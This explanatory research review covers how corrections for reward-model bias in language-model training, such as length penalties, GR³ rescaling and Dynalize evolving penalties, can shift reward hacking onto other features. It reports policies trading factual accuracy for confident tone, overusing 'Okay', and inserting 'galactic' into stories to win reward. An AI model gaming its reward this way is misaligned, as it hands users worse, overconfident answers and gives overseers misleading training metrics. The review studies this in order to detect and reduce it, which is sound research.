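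Knowing the true quality of the audited responses doesn't help, because the outcome depends on responses that the audit does not contain. The proof applies only when the audit responses come from a source other than the reference policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. A developer who samples the audit responses from the reference policy and knows β can weight each response by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy will write. This often fails in practice because a few samples would dominate the estimate. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point above another gets about 22,000 times the weight.

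The theorem shows that an audit can be uninformative, but not how often this happens. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. An audit score is useful for choosing between reward models, but it does not guarantee that a particular correction worked.

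Accuracy benchmarks also don't detect changes in the scale of the reward, which affect the policy in the same way as a change in β. Removing a feature can raise or lower the scale. Suppose the weights are 0.5 on length and 1 on each of the other two features, and length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with them in the audit. Length partly cancels the other features, so subtracting it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, and the policy optimises harder for the features that remain.

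### What would be enough to measure

According to the second theorem, the average true quality and the averages of the spurious features, measured on responses from both trained policies, are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost immediately, since the outcomes are defined by those averages. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure. Some of the measurements are hard to obtain, because true quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate and someone has to decide which features are spurious.

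The theory rests on several assumptions:

- Each interaction consists of one prompt and one response, and training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective.
- Rewards and features are bounded, and no feature is a combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text.
- Averages capture the changes that matter. A policy that became much more confident on half the prompts and less so on the rest could appear unchanged.

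The proof is short because it assumes normal distributions and linear rewards, but the simulations with a curved reward produce the same outcomes. The definitions cover any correction that reduces the reward's measured reliance on a feature, including a directional penalty that does this. A developer who measures five features can conclude only that the bias did not move to any of those five.

### A length penalty during GRPO

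The main experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the heavily curated reward models, minus a charge for length:

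$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where n is the number of tokens. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, a hundred extra tokens cost eight points of reward.

This method subtracts length from the reward while the policy trains. It leaves the reward model unchanged and does not penalise its sensitivity.

The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Each policy had to give an answer and estimate the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which each policy answered with a single letter.

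| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

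Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

At λ = 8, responses were shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4 points. Training without the length penalty produced neither change, so the penalty was responsible. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but mostly within the noise. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no clear trend.

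The researchers classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution, with factual accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the second spurious feature. They argue that reward models score confident answers higher, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through length can earn it by sounding confident instead. This explanation is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model penalises hedging. The reward model also has other weaknesses a policy might exploit. In an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy that kept length fixed, it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a stronger language model rated unfavourably, including invented supporting details.

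Length is also linked to sycophancy in language models' responses. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement too, although the GRPO experiment showed no such shift.

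A directional penalty could also fail while the reward model is being trained, by shifting weight onto a correlated feature, as happened with bold text in the earlier two-feature calculation. Subtracting length from a finished reward leaves its reliance on other features unchanged, so any substitution happens in the policy. Rajput's penalised reward model is the closest test of the directional penalty, but it has not been used to train a policy, so nobody knows how large the combined effect of substitution in the reward model and the policy would be.

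### Are shorter answers simply less accurate?

A simpler possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that a policy under pressure to be brief leaves out reasoning or detail it needs to get an answer right. This would be ordinary overcorrection, and the small rise in confidence would be a side effect.

The stable MMLU score is consistent with both explanations, because each answer is a single letter and cannot be shortened. It does show that the penalty did not broadly damage the policy's knowledge.

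The TriviaQA result is some evidence against the simpler explanation. TriviaQA answers are usually a name or a date, and the test asks only for a guess and a probability, so brevity should do little harm unless the unpenalised policy used extra words to work towards an answer. That remains possible, because the experiment measured length on chat prompts, not on the trivia questions.

When answers are checked automatically, training can shorten a model's output without making it less accurate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a different length correction to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, where wrong answers earned no reward however short they were. On the MATH500 test, average output fell from 3,994 to 1,764 tokens and accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.0%. A learned reward model, by contrast, can miss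 errors, so a policy trained against it may become less accurate as its outputs get shorter.

The simpler explanation does not account for the rise in stated confidence or the weaker link between confidence and correctness, but these are the smaller part of the result. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. That fall also varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

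There was also little length bias to correct. Without the penalty, GRPO lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training capped them at 256 tokens. The researchers chose the penalty's size without estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so the penalty may have created a bias towards brevity.

A developer could settle much of this by limiting the unpenalised policy to the number of tokens that the penalised one uses on each trivia question. If the unpenalised policy's accuracy also dropped to 41%, brevity would be the cause. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm that does not show up in response length or MMLU scores. There is weaker evidence that the policy replaced length with confidence.

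### Two published corrections and a survey of thirty

The researchers also re-evaluated two corrections for finished reward models: LOESS calibration, which subtracts a fitted length curve, and the linear probe from *One Bias After Another*, which projects out a length direction. Several of the researchers also worked on that paper, so they were partly testing their own method. They applied the corrections to the same five reward models and used best-of-N selection.

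When Fein and colleagues tested LOESS calibration, the correlation between reward and length almost vanished across prompts but not within them. On AlpacaEval, calibration left all four newer reward models with a negative correlation within prompts, meaning a bias against longer responses, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, it left all five models with a positive correlation within prompts, meaning a bias towards longer responses, and for the four newer models the correlation was further from zero than before.

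The effects on quality were mixed. Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval below the uncorrected baseline in two cases and raised it in two others, and it reduced GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of the losses were larger than sampling noise. The linear probe did better, harming only one reward model, as in Fein and colleagues' own test. The re-evaluation did not measure confidence or other untargeted features, so its results don't show whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

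The paper's survey covers 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning:

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True quality rose, but no report on a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true quality | 13 |

None of the 30 works provides enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of the corrections may still have worked, because this finding is only about what was reported, and most of the works predate the standard applied here. Favourable policy results, such as those for DIR and CausalRM, are mainly accuracy scores and win rates, so they also leave open whether the mitigation succeeded.

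*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that developers run best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run with the corrected reward, starting from at least two unrelated reference policies, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. This takes little compute compared with training a new reward model.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues locate the problem in the subtraction. When a developer subtracts a charge for length, a short answer earns the same bonus whether it is good or bad, so the policy can raise its reward by becoming brief and ignoring quality. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

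$$\hat r = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

Here ℓ is the length of a response and ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses sampled for the same prompt. With α = 0.33, the value used in the experiments, the factor is 0.86 for a response half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. Halving an average-length response therefore adds about 0.10 to a reward of 0.9 but only 0.01 to a reward of 0.1, so a poor response gains almost nothing by being short.

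Multiplication only makes sense if the reward has a meaningful zero. A Bradley-Terry reward doesn't, and when scores are negative the formula would reward length. The researchers solve this by taking the difference between each response's score and that of a reference response, then passing it through the logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Early in training, they check whether a response with the group's highest reward and average length would still score at least as well as the group's average, and they choose the largest α for which this holds in at least 99.9% of cases. A much larger α of 1.0 made answers shorter but lost most of the improvement in quality. When they subtracted the penalty instead of multiplying by it, every penalty strength they tried lowered the underlying task reward, which kept rising under multiplication.

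In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues used two Qwen3 models as policies and the same Skywork reward model as in the GRPO experiment above. Each cell gives the benchmark score, followed by the average number of tokens.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
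| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers, while GR³ prevented nearly all of that growth and matched or beat GRPO's scores. The results also show how much a reward model's apparent bias depends on the policy. Training against the same reward model lengthened Llama's responses by 12 tokens under a 256-token limit and Qwen's by more than a thousand without one. Fein and colleagues had tested this reward model on fixed mathematics solutions and found a bias against wordiness.

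These results don't contradict the GRPO experiment with Llama, because that experiment tested factual recall and confidence but not the quality of chat answers. The GR³ experiments tested chat quality but reported no measure of confidence. GR³ could be a successful mitigation or a contaminated success. It also still penalises useful length. If two answers to the same prompt score equally well, the longer one receives the lower reward even if it is more complete. Like the subtracted penalty, GR³ changes the reward during policy training but does not change the reward model's sensitivity.

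### Penalties that follow the policy

A developer can watch what the policy does and respond, without naming every style in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called Dynalize that automates this. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits among the responses that the reward model favours, and may add one new penalty, written as a short description. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the policy loses half a point for each penalty that applies. The program removes a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

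The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks for 200 steps each. In the first, the policy replied to patients as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, the policy wrote short stories. Language models graded the results on two outside benchmarks, MindEval (from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (from 0 to 100).

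| | Counselling: best score | Counselling: final score | Stories: best score | Stories: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was optimised against the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A developer listing nuisance features in advance would be unlikely to include that word.

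The evolving penalties prevented most of the decline and also raised the best score. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have recovered much of the difference in final scores, but a developer needs an outside benchmark to find that point. In counselling, the largest gain by far was on MindEval's scale for natural, non-formulaic communication, which is close to what the penalties target. The other four scales improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The overall advantage held when two other language models graded the same conversations, but no human graders took part.

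Dynalize examines the policy's own responses, as the second theorem requires, but it does not measure whether its penalties cause substitution. At least two of the 20 counselling penalties target hedging, such as opening an observation with "tell me if this misses the mark". These penalties push the policy towards a more confident tone, the same feature that increased in the GRPO experiment. Baldo and colleagues did not test whether the policy's confidence remained justified.

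They tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the habits that Dynalize had found. In each pair, a high-scoring reply with none of the habits was preferred to a reply with at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model, but its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

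As before, the benchmark scores of a policy trained on the new reward model rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The team ran Dynalize again with this model and got 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. But about half closely resemble earlier ones, such as the penalties for asking several questions at once or repeating the patient's words, so retraining had not fully removed the habits it targeted. Others were new, including one for replies as short as "Night", whereas the first set had mostly penalised long-winded replies.
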